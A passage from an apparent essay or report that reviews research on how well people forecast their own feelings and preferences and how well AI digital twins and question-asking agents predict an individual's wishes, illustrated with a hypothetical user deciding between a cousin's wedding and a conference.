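Levine and colleagues then tried making the question clearer. Before an exam, they asked some students two extra questions, about how they would feel about their grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Most students got a lower grade than they had expected. Among these students, those who answered only the usual question predicted a general happiness of 4.42 and later reported 6.36, an error of almost two points. Those who also answered the extra questions predicted 5.40 and later reported 6.03, an error two thirds smaller.

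Their review of 84 earlier studies found the same pattern. When researchers asked after a delay, people had overestimated their feelings by an average of 0.80 standard deviations if the question was about general feelings, and by 0.37 if it was about the event. When researchers asked about the event straight away, people did not overestimate on average.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013) objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* that the review left out contrary studies and misclassified others. When they excluded conditions designed to reduce the bias, the 0.37 figure rose to 0.53. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the broad pattern held after these corrections, and that the disputed figure came from only seven studies.

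They also ran a new experiment in which people read a summary of a news story about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. Their average forecast was 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Among other groups who read the article, those who rated their feelings at once averaged 4.33, not significantly below the forecast. Those who first answered questions about the writing averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. Ratings of a strong feeling can evidently drop within minutes once something else has a person's attention.

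Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood. They disagree about how well people predict their feelings about the event itself, and I see no reason to treat either estimate as final.

If Ruth says she would be miserable about missing the wedding, she may well be right about how she would feel whenever it came up, but wrong about how she would feel over June as a whole. An agent that later checked only her general mood would conclude that she had misjudged herself. But she may care about the wedding for reasons that have little to do with her average mood that month.

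### Forecasts in everyday life

Elections and breakups are rare, and an agent like Ruth's mostly deals with smaller things. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026), 209 people in Australia rated their feelings nine times a day for a week. They predicted their feelings for the week at the start, and each evening they predicted their feelings for the next day. In a second study, 69 college students and Stanford alumni kept a diary for two weeks. Each morning they named the event they were least looking forward to and predicted how it would make them feel, and that evening they rated how it had made them feel.

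Two other studies used events from people's own lives. *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* (Christophe and Hansenne, 2021) asked 295 people about a personal event four weeks away, such as dinner at a mother-in-law's house or a grandson's first birthday. *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* (Villinger, Wahl and colleagues, 2020) had 73 people predict how much they would enjoy their food and then rate what they ate over two weeks, 2,898 meals and snacks in total.

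| Forecast | People | Scale | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings tomorrow | 209 | 0–100 | 2 to 3 too high |
| Negative feelings tomorrow | 209 | 0–100 | 0 to 6 too high |
| Negative feelings over the next week | 209 | 0–100 | 8 to 16 too high |
| Negative feelings about the day's least welcome event | 69 | 1–5 | 0.16 too high |
| Feeling after a personal event in four weeks | 295 | 1–10 | 0.5 too low |
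| Enjoyment of meals over two weeks | 73 | 0–100 | 1 too low |

Where the table gives a range, the larger error comes from comparing forecasts with ratings people made at the time, and the smaller from comparing them with ratings people made looking back.

Apart from the weekly forecasts of negative feelings, these errors are small, and Moeck and colleagues conclude that people are reasonably accurate in daily life. But averages can hide individual errors. In the eating study, 30 people expected to enjoy their food more than they did and 43 expected to enjoy it less, so their errors largely cancelled out. The typical gap between a person's forecast and their rating of a meal was about 16 points, ranging from 3 to 41 points across people. Some of that gap was unavoidable, since a single forecast for a fortnight cannot match the rating of every meal.

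People also overestimated how much their feelings would change from one day to the next. When someone in the Australian study predicted 10 points more negative feeling than was usual for her, she felt only about 2.5 points more. Forecasts about particular unpleasant events were more accurate, and about half of the predicted change occurred.

Ruth's agent can't correct her predictions of her feelings simply by scaling them down, because the direction of the error varies. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (Patel and Urry, 2024) lists recent studies in which people overestimated their feelings, underestimated them or got them about right, depending partly on the event and the emotion. To know which way to correct Ruth, the agent would need a record of her forecasts and later ratings, which it could get only by asking her.

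### Learning from someone who has been there

Another person's experience can sometimes be a better guide than one's own imagination. Gilbert and colleagues (2009) tested this with five-minute speed dates in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*. According to Time, some women saw a photograph and a short profile of the man they were about to meet, while others saw only the rating from 1 to 100 that another woman had given her own date with him. Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date and rated it afterwards.

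The women who saw only the rating made more accurate predictions, and National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports that seeing the rating halved their error. The main comparison covered just 25 women, but a second experiment, in which 88 students predicted their reactions to a peer's evaluation, gave the same result. Discover's *In terms of enjoyment other people know you better than you do* reports that 84 percent of the women still thought a profile and photograph would be more useful for a future date.

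Later work supports part of this. A National Science Foundation grant summary reports that people in a Korean sample also underused others' reports, and that strangers' reports were as useful as friends', though people expected friends' to be better. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*, found that others' reports improved forecasts but had less influence once people had information about the event. Ruth would know a lot about her cousin's wedding, so she might give other guests' opinions little weight.

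An agent can draw on millions of such reports from people such as wedding guests and conference speakers. If one stranger's rating can predict Ruth's experience better than her own imagination can, that many ratings might seem to make asking her unnecessary. A simple calculation shows how much the agent could learn from the ratings alone.

Suppose people's enjoyment of an event varies around the average with a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100. If the agent uses one random guest's rating to predict Ruth's, its typical error is 20 × √2, or about 28 points, because both she and the guest may differ from the average. With a million ratings, the agent can estimate the average almost exactly, so its typical error falls to 20, and more ratings would barely help. To do better, it has to learn how Ruth differs from other guests. If its records about her explain half the variance between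 people, the error falls to about 14.

The method therefore works best where people react alike. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports Gilbert's view that other people's experiences are a poor guide when reactions vary widely. Even a person's own usual reaction only partly predicts how much they will enjoy a particular meal. In the eating study, roughly half of the variation in enjoyment came from differences between people, and the rest came from changes from one meal to the next for the same person.

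The dating experiment also measured only enjoyment. Even if a thousand guests told Ruth's agent that weddings with long speeches are dull, she might still want to go because her cousin would be hurt if she didn't.

### Explaining choices one never made

Besides misjudging their future feelings, people can misjudge, or at least misremember, their present preferences. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In most rounds, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the fifteen, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

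Participants noticed no more than 26 percent of the switches between the face they had chosen and the one they had rejected, even counting suspicions they mentioned only afterwards. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness." Many participants gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had.

The same group later found the same effect with jam and tea in a supermarket, where shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches overall and up to half when the two flavours were very different. In a 2012 survey of moral opinions, the researchers secretly reversed two statements that each of 160 people had just rated. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had originally said. In 2013, Steenfeldt-Kristensen and Thornton reproduced the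 effect independently of this group, using objects that people chose by touch.

These experiments don't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Someone may really prefer one face and still forget, a few seconds later, which it was. The experiments cast more doubt on people's explanations and on their ability to spot a mistake in a record of what they said. If Ruth's agent recorded her answer wrongly and wrote, "You said you'd rather speak at the conference, so I've drafted a refusal", she might approve the draft and even supply a reason. The agent would then have what looked like two pieces of evidence for the wrong answer. A 2014 experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues suggests that the mistake could last, because people who had accepted a switched photograph became more likely to choose that face later.

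### Preferences that change with the question

Ruth's answer could also depend on how the agent puts the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic demonstrated this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), using pairs of bets. A typical pair from this line of research looks like this:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Otherwise | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 35 in 36 to win $4 | Lose $1 | $3.86 |
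| Riskier | 11 in 36 to win $16 | Lose $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people choose the safer of two bets, but ask a higher price for the riskier one if they own both and have to sell. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students did this every time they had chosen the safer bet. People seem to pay more attention to the amount they could win when setting a price, and more to the odds when choosing. Lichtenstein and Slovic took such results as evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering, instead of looking up ones they already have.

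The finding has held up well. Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated it with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists Grether and Plott tried to show that the effect would disappear under proper financial incentives, but it persisted. Experience can weaken it, though. In 1990, Chu and Chu traded with people whose prices contradicted their choices, so that the inconsistency repeatedly cost them money, and most soon stopped contradicting themselves.

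The two bets in the table are worth almost the same on average, so someone who wavers between them loses very little. The result is weaker evidence about choices in which one option is clearly better for the person. Ruth's choice between the wedding and the conference may be of either kind. If she says she would rather go to the wedding, but would want a large payment to give up the conference, then either the choice is close or the question was badly understood. Her agent would discover this by asking both ways, whereas a single question would produce one confident-looking answer.

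### Comparing people with outsiders

People's mistakes about themselves do not show that anyone else would do better. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* (Barkan, 2024) describes several cases in which outsiders misjudged how other people felt or what they wanted. In one, students in the Midwest predicted that Californians would be much happier because of the climate, but the two groups reported the same well-being. In another, cancer doctors refused to give a drug for 30 days without a break, which they considered inhumane, but patients preferred that schedule to three shorter courses spread over months. The second case is weak evidence because the story came from a representative promoting the drug.

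In Barkan's own experiment, 120 students planned whether they would take a second gamble after winning or losing the first, then decided again once they knew the result. When they decided for themselves, they became more cautious than planned after a win and bolder after a loss. When they decided for a close friend, they became bolder than planned after a win and more cautious after a loss. The experiment does not show what the friends would have wanted.

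Even in the speed-dating study, the women who saw another woman's rating still made their own forecasts, with better information, so the result doesn't show that outsiders predict people's preferences better than people predict their own. This suggests that Ruth's agent should tell her what other guests thought and then ask her.

The forecasting studies also rely on people's own reports to decide who was right. Students who expected a breakup to make them miserable were judged wrong because other students said they were fairly happy after one, and Moeck and colleagues compared each person's forecast with what that person said later. The result can depend on which later report they use. People overestimated the next day's negative feelings by almost 6 points compared with their ratings during the day, but not at all compared with their summary that evening.

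To test whether an outsider knows Ruth better than she knows herself, researchers would have to ask both the same question in advance and compare their answers with what she later reports. If the question were about her considered values, they would also have to give her time and information before taking her final answer. The forecasting experiments did not include this step.

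## Studies of how well AI predicts a person's answers

Researchers have run a similar test on language models. They ask a model to answer questions as a particular person would, then compare its answers with the person's own answers to the same questions. The results are relevant to the argument's second premise, that an agent can misjudge how someone will react.

### How researchers build and score a twin

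In this research, a digital twin is a language model given data about one real person and told to answer as that person would. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for later work. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 Americans, asking about their lives and their views on current issues. To make each twin, the researchers put the person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the model's prompt and told it to imitate the speaker.

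The twins and the people then answered the same questions, including 177 from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. Two weeks later the people answered them again and gave the same answer 81.25 percent of the time. Park and colleagues divide each twin's accuracy by the person's consistency, because it seems unfair to fault a twin for missing an answer that the person would have changed within two weeks. The twins matched 68.85 percent of people's first answers, for a score of about 0.85 (68.85 ÷ 81.25). Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71.

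These twins got nearly one answer in three wrong, although their score of 0.85 could be mistaken for 85 percent accuracy. The score can also exceed 1. Suppose Ruth has a 90 percent chance of saying yes each time someone asks her whether family comes before work. Her answers on two different days will agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the time. A twin that always says yes will be right 90 percent of the time, for a score of 0.90 / 0.82, or about 1.10. In principle, then, a model could predict Ruth's next answer better than her last answer does.

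### What a high score can hide

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions over four sessions. They held back 88 questions, mostly from classic experiments on judgement and a study of what people would buy at different prices, and built an AI twin of each person from their other answers. Twins earned partial credit for near misses. For example, if a person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin was off by one step out of a possible six and scored 0.83.

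The twins scored 71.7 percent on average, which is about 88 percent of the 81.7 percent that people scored when they repeated the questions. But the scoring gives generous partial credit, so random guessing scored 59.2 percent, or 72 percent of the people's score. The twins closed only about 56 percent of the gap between random guessing and people's own consistency. The same calculation for the General Social Survey, where random guessing scores 27 percent, gives about 77 percent.

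The twins also reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects found in the people. One question described a flu that kills 10 percent of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5 percent of those who take it. About 45 percent of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4 percent of their twins.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the same twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the original participants, measuring 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article. They also tried giving the model less information about each person.

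| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving a model hundreds of a person's answers about personality, money and reasoning made its predictions only 0.002 more accurate than demographic facts alone, a difference small enough to be chance. The answers raised the correlation more, which reflects whether people who give higher answers to a question have twins that do too. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while full twins might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one, but the full twins put the two people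 in the right order.

Peng and colleagues trace the weak results to five distortions.

| Distortion | What the study found | What it could mean for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Twins varied less than people on 154 of 164 outcomes | Her twin gives the answer most people would give |
| Stereotyping | Twins were closer to a model that knew only demographics than to the real person | It answers for women of her age and income |
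| Uneven accuracy | Twins did better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views | It may work better for her than for some of her relatives |
| Ideological bias | Twins were more accepting than people of hiring by algorithm and online targeting | It underestimates how much she minds being tracked |
| Excessive rationality | Twins showed knowledge and reasoning that people lacked | It assumes she has read the small print |

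Some of these distortions shrank when Park and colleagues reran their study with Claude Opus 5.5, giving it survey answers as well as the interview. Across 200 people, the twins' answers matched those of the person they represented 73 percent of the time and those of a model with no personal information 64 percent of the time. Twins based on demographics agreed with the generic model more than with the person. The fuller data removed about half of the typical error across eight measures of distortion.

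The two studies differ partly because they tested different things. The interviews in the Park study contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. If someone mentioned being a full-time student, for example, the model could infer that she probably had no supervisor at work. There was less information for predicting people's choices in five economic games played for real money. Even with Opus 5.5, no twin built by prompting predicted those choices more closely than the average choice did, and fuller data did not help. Ruth's agent may therefore state her opinions quite well but be poor at predicting what she will do when she has something to lose.

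### How much of the prediction is about the person

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) separate how well a twin predicts people in general from how well it predicts one person. They subtract the average answer to each question, so only the differences between people remain. In four public datasets, the average of other people's answers predicted each person's answer better than the language model did, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. Ruth's agent couldn't use such an average for tonight's letter, because nobody has surveyed other people about her cousin's wedding. But the result shows that a model can look accurate while capturing very little about the individual.

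Ahn and colleagues found that people's departures from the average answer are mostly stable rather than random. On the questions that Twin-2K-500 participants answered twice, about 61 percent of the variation was stable between the two occasions. Only a small part of this stable variation came from people who tend to give high or low answers to everything. Most of it was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The AI twins recovered about a tenth of this stable, question-specific variation, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent.

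One remembered answer to the right question was therefore far more useful than hundreds of answers to other questions. This supports asking Ruth, but also asking her only once and keeping a record. If she has told her agent how she feels about family weddings, her answer will probably be a good but imperfect guide to how she feels about the next wedding.

The size of the gap depended on the subject. The twins recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific variation on ten questions about whether people supported various policies, but less than 1 percent on 29 questions about other subjects. Political opinions tend to be correlated, so a model can infer one from another more easily than it can infer how someone will react to an unusual gamble.

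Newer models have not clearly closed the gap. Ahn and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1 on the new studies, and that further training on people's answers made two models worse at this part of the task. In Zhang and Ma (2026), *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, several models scored between 67.8 and 72.0 percent accuracy on the held-back Twin-2K-500 questions, similar to the original result. On individual questions, the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers was mostly below 0.30. The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 behavioural effects. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced the most, but it was not the most accurate at predicting individuals.

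In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) report a much better result. They built twins of 500 people from a German survey on work, family and household life, with more than 900 questions and answers per person. On 183 questions whose answers the models had not seen, the best accuracy was 78.8 percent and the best correlation was 0.590, three times the correlation in the funhouse study. These are the best results from 60 combinations of model and method, so they may be slightly inflated. The survey answers may also be easier to infer from one another than reactions to a new experiment, since a person's job, hours and income are closely related.

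Even so, a year of Ruth's bills, appointments and letters is more like the German data than like a personality test. Kinzinger and Hartmann also found that, with all the available data, models were more accurate when given the raw record of past answers than a written summary of the person. If this carries over to personal assistants, Ruth's agent should keep what she said, not just a description of the kind of person she is.

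### Using twins in place of people

Some companies already sell digital twins as substitutes for survey respondents. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (September 2026), Wang, Hunt and colleagues calculated how many human answers such twins could replace. Suppose a study needs 1,000 people but has recruited only 900. Predictions for other people can help make up the difference, but only as far as they correlate with people's actual answers. If the correlation is ρ, predictions can remove at most a share ρ² of the statistical uncertainty, however many twins the researchers add. To replace the missing tenth, ρ² must exceed 0.1, so the correlation must be above about 0.316.

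Wang and colleagues measured the correlation in 12 of the Twin-2K-500 experiments, comparing people only with others who had seen the same version of a question. The highest correlation was 0.260 and the median was 0.028. In 500 simulations of each experiment at its original size, the twins never made up the missing 10 percent. Smaller simulated studies occasionally succeeded, at best in 17.8 percent of attempts.

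In one experiment, people became more willing to gamble when the question described the options as losses, and the twins showed a similar, slightly larger effect on average. But the correlation between twins and people was 0.003, so the twins gave almost no information about who had reacted more strongly than others.

These twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, and many of the questions had little to do with the information they were given. The researchers therefore added a more favourable test, on how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, where knowing someone's party should help a great deal. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation of the six models tested, at 0.222. That is still low, but the study concerns the precision of group averages, which Ruth's agent doesn't need. The study is useful to the agent because it shows that sounding like the public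 is no evidence of sounding like a particular person such as Ruth.

### Answering only when confident

An agent can predict some of a person's answers and ask for the rest. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, Chan, Di and colleagues (2025) tested an AI twin that answered some survey questions for 88 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Each worker first gave demographic details and completed three short surveys on subjects such as crime, health and immigration. GPT-4o then predicted that worker's answers to 43 further questions on a seven-point scale. The twin filled in an answer if the model gave it a probability above 75 percent, and otherwise the worker answered the question.

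To check the twin, the researchers also had the workers answer the questions it had kept to answer itself, and showed them its predictions only afterwards. They also recorded how the twin would have answered the questions it passed to the workers.

| Questions | Share | Average error of the twin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Kept by the twin | 51.1% | 0.97 |
| Passed to the worker | 48.9% | About 1.48 |
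| All | 100% | 1.22 |

The figure for the questions passed on can be calculated from the other two. The twin's confidence was informative, since it did better on the questions it kept. If the workers' own answers count as correct, the average error across the whole survey falls from 1.22 to about 0.50, and the workers answer only half as many questions.

Most of that improvement came simply from asking people some of the questions. If the twin had referred the same share of questions to people at random, the average error would have been about 0.62. Choosing the questions by confidence lowered it further, to 0.50, a worthwhile but modest gain.

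The model's confidence was also probably too high. If it had been exactly right on 75 percent of the questions it kept, its other answers would have had to be almost four points off on average to produce an error of 0.97. More likely, it was exactly right less often than its stated confidence implied. Confidence seems to have been a less reliable guide here than in the DeepMind experiment on factual accuracy. The researchers chose the 75 percent cut-off to balance accuracy against the number of questions the twin could answer, and a different person or subject might need a different cut-off.

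For Ruth's agent, there is also the problem that a one-point error matters little on an opinion survey but can change the answer to a yes-or-no question. The agent would have to consider the stakes too, which the crowd-work system did not account for.

### Predicting how outcomes will feel

So far the models have predicted survey answers and choices in experiments. To judge whether a refusal would be good for Ruth, an agent may also have to predict how she will feel about the result. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models facts about 64,000 people in 64 countries, such as their income, health and employment, and had the models predict each person's life satisfaction.

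The language models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were off by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.37 for a standard statistical model. The statistical model had an advantage because it had learned from the answers of other people in the same survey. The language models tested are also well behind current ones.

The models gave too little weight to income and to how free people felt to run their own lives, and too much to unemployment and poor health. Three of the four also greatly overestimated the importance of education. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that the models reflect how people write about these things. People often describe education as a sign of success and unemployment as a disaster, and the models may base their predictions of satisfaction on those associations.

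To test this explanation, the researchers gave the models made-up studies that linked life satisfaction to absurd circumstances, such as hearing unicorn voices or having a dinosaur as a companion. Three of the four models then extended the findings smoothly to similar-sounding descriptions that the studies had not mentioned. An agent that reasons this way might expect Ruth to be miserable about missing a wedding mainly because people often write that weddings are important.

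In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (October 2026), Marks and Vollberg asked models how winning or losing various sums would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. When the models rated each sum separately, eight of nine consistently gave gains stronger ratings than losses of the same size. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale but equally large losses only about halfway to the bottom.

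People in the same task rate gains and losses about equally. When people make choices, however, a loss typically counts about twice as much as an equal gain. The models showed little of this loss aversion in their choices, so an agent like them might accept gambles that its user would refuse.

The ratings depended heavily on how the researchers asked for them. When two of the models rated all the sums together, one no longer gave extra weight to gains, and the other gave slightly more weight to losses than to gains. If Ruth's agent is comparing the talk with the wedding, it should probably rate them together, because rating them separately could exaggerate the appeal of the talk and understate the cousin's hurt.

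Marks and Vollberg asked the models to answer in the first person, so their results do not directly show how a model would predict someone else's feelings. The same caution applies to *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), which compared happiness ratings from several OpenAI models with people's and found that the models had a more positive baseline. If this positive bias carries over to predictions about users, an agent will tend to think its decisions turned out well.

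### Relatives as predictors

An agent that sometimes misjudges Ruth might still predict her preferences more accurately than her family does. The closest human comparison comes from medicine, where relatives often have to say what treatment an unconscious patient would want. Researchers can test how well relatives do this by comparing their predictions with the answers of patients who are still well enough to respond.

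Even relatives with the legal power to decide for a patient are probably often wrong about what the patient wants. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) reports that relatives and other representatives misidentify patients' preferences in a third to a half of cases. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (Balch, Chatham and colleagues, 2024) states that decisions by estranged family, friends and court-appointed representatives are often no better than chance. These findings are compatible, because the second concerns people who may hardly know the patient, and being wrong half the time is no better than chance when the question is whether to accept a treatment. Both papers are reviews that mention earlier findings in passing, so neither settles the exact figure.

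Prince and colleagues cite research in which only about 70 percent of patients' preferences for end-of-life care stayed the same over time. A patient's old instruction may therefore be only somewhat more reliable than a relative's guess, though the figures come from different studies and cannot be compared precisely.

In the research these reviews describe, no AI system has predicted the treatment choices of unconscious patients better than their relatives. Balch and colleagues found that tools for this were still theoretical. They instead reviewed 68 studies in which machine learning predicted how patients would describe their own health after treatment, most often their pain and mobility after surgery. The usual measure was the chance that a model would correctly rank a patient who reported a good result above one who didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the best models in each study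 averaged 0.78, with results between 0.42 and 0.94.

In studies that measured which information helped prediction most, patients' own reports from before the treatment repeatedly ranked first or second, so the predictions depended on someone having asked the patients how they were. Only three of the 68 studies used language models, all of an older kind, so current systems might do better with the same information.

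### Where the errors are largest

An AI's average accuracy matters less to Ruth than its accuracy about her, and the errors are larger for some people than for others. In the life-satisfaction study, all the models did worst on the least satisfied people, who rated their lives at 4 or below, and best on people who rated theirs between 6 and 8. Zhang and Ma found a similar pattern in opinions and decisions, where the twins' guesses were too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones. Any cautious predictor will do this to some extent, because a guess near the average is safest when there is little evidence. As a result, an agent is most likely to misjudge people when they differ most from everyone else.

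*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026), which studied predicting personality from people's writing, also warns that a low average error is not evidence that a model can predict individuals. In many of its tests, the models' predictions were close to those they would have made for anyone. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

New situations cause further errors. People tend to stick with whichever option is preselected. The twins in the funhouse study did so too when the researchers used a famous experiment, but not when they used a new one they had designed to test the same tendency. The famous experiment was probably in the models' training data. Zhang and Ma also had twins answer questions from different stages of the Covid-19 pandemic. Giving the models the date and recent events made little difference to their accuracy, although they usually recognised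 this information.

Models also predict less accurately for groups that appear less often in their training data. After accounting for income, health and similar factors, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that life satisfaction differed between countries by as much as three points, but the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the American level. The models underestimated life satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and overestimated it in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. Errors were generally larger in poorer countries with less internet access.

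Better data about each person can reduce this unfairness. With Claude Opus 5.5, twins based only on demographics were 6.9 percentage points more accurate for the best-predicted education group than for the worst. Adding interviews and surveys cut this gap to 2.7 points, which was no larger than the difference in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers. The gap between income groups fell from 3.7 to 2.6 points, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9.

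More data helps much less if it is about the wrong subject, and nearly all the data Ruth's agent has on her is about work, not family.

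## Controlled tests of AI agents that ask

An agent that knows too little about someone can start work anyway and learn from that person's reactions. *AssistanceZero* tests this in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see, so it has to work out the design from what the person does. There are more than 10^400 possible designs. Both gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for every mistake.

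An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed while still guessing the design were wrong. The researchers then trained a network to predict the design and the person's next moves, and the assistant used these predictions to plan. With a simulated builder, the new assistant built 26 percent of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179.

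The researchers also tested the new assistant with real people, who each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it four ways in random order: alone, with the new assistant, with a conventionally trained assistant, and with an expert human player. The conventional assistant had been trained to predict builders' moves and then to imitate a human helper, similar to the early stages of chatbot training. People rated the new assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the conventional one and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone.

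The conventional assistant had only nine recorded sessions of a human helper to imitate, so a lack of data may explain some of its poor performance. The new assistant learned from corrections and never asked a question in words. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. This is good evidence that an assistant can learn what someone wants while it works, without interrupting them. But a Minecraft player can spot and remove a misplaced block within seconds, whereas Ruth might not hear about a badly judged letter for months.

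### Noticing what is missing, and asking in time

In longer tasks, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. An agent might spend 30 steps building a report around calendar quarters before it learns that the user meant fiscal ones. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much an answer helps at different points in a task. They used 84 tasks whose instructions lacked something important and supplied the missing information 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the way through, whether or not the agent would have asked. In other runs, the agent had full instructions from the start or never received the missing information. The study included more than 6,000 runs with four models.

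The table covers two of the benchmarks, one about using software tools and one about repairing code, and gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. A missing goal means the agent does not know what to produce, and a missing input means it does not know which data to use.

| What was missing | Full instructions | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
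| Goal, tool use | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, tool use | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, code repair | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, code repair | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the tool-use tasks, agents that learned the goal early did almost as well as those that knew it from the start, but learning it halfway through helped very little. The benefit of learning missing inputs declined more gradually. For example, if Ruth asks her agent to arrange her travel for June, it should find out whether she is going to the wedding before it books anything, but it can ask about trains later.

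*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* warns in its summary that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Only some of the detailed results support this. In the code-repair tasks, even the answers that came latest were much better than none. A third benchmark, on simulated office work, showed little effect of timing, probably because agents seldom succeeded there even with full instructions. Each row of the table is also based on fewer than 30 combinations of task and model.

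Gulati and colleagues then let three models decide whether to ask. Each completed 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information, which a simulated user could supply. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43 percent of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50 percent of the way through. Some of the gaps were harmless, so not asking was not always a mistake, but the models clearly differed in how readily they asked about the same kind of gap.

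Asking more questions did not lead to more success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 11 percent of its sessions and GPT-5.2 completed 3 percent. The researchers suggest that the quality of questions may matter more than their number, but they also describe GPT-5.2's questions as more specific. The difference in completion rates may instead reflect how well each model did office work. All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask at different rates.

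### Adapting to how much people want to be asked

A well-timed question can still annoy someone who would rather not be consulted. In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can adjust to such preferences. They defined 31 preferences about how an agent should behave, such as whether it should confirm every step, and gave each simulated user one. The users revealed their preference only through how they wrote. For example, a user who liked a fast pace might put the whole request into one short message.

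The test records each request for confirmation as an action, like a database search, so the number of requests can be compared with the number a given user would want. Other language models rated each conversation from 1 to 5. Agents that took account of users' preferences scored 7.6 percent higher on average for user experience, and 18.5 percent higher for matching those preferences.

| Model | Ordinary agent | Preference-aware agent | Gain |
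|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.75 | 4.19 | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.18 | 3.55 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.57 | 3.70 | 3.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 3.67 | 3.80 | 3.6% |

Efficiency, which covers needless steps and delays, remained the lowest-rated part of the experience for every model. The gains are modest and depend on ratings by AI judges, which correlated with people's ratings at 0.52 to 0.78.

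An agent that adapts in this way is learning a preference about the process, as Christiano proposed for the delivery robot. Ruth would get fewer questions without having to write a rule. But the agent can't infer from her dislike of confirmations how bad a particular mistake would be for her. She might be glad not to confirm forty restaurant bookings and still be appalled that the agent declined the wedding invitation without asking her.

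### Questions people cannot answer yet

Most tests of clarifying questions assume that the user knows the answers. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that this is often false, and that agents should help people form preferences as well as ask about them. Someone buying her first hiking boots may not know that the depth of the lugs on the sole affects which ground she can safely walk on, so she cannot say how deep she wants them until somebody explains this. This fits the evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them.

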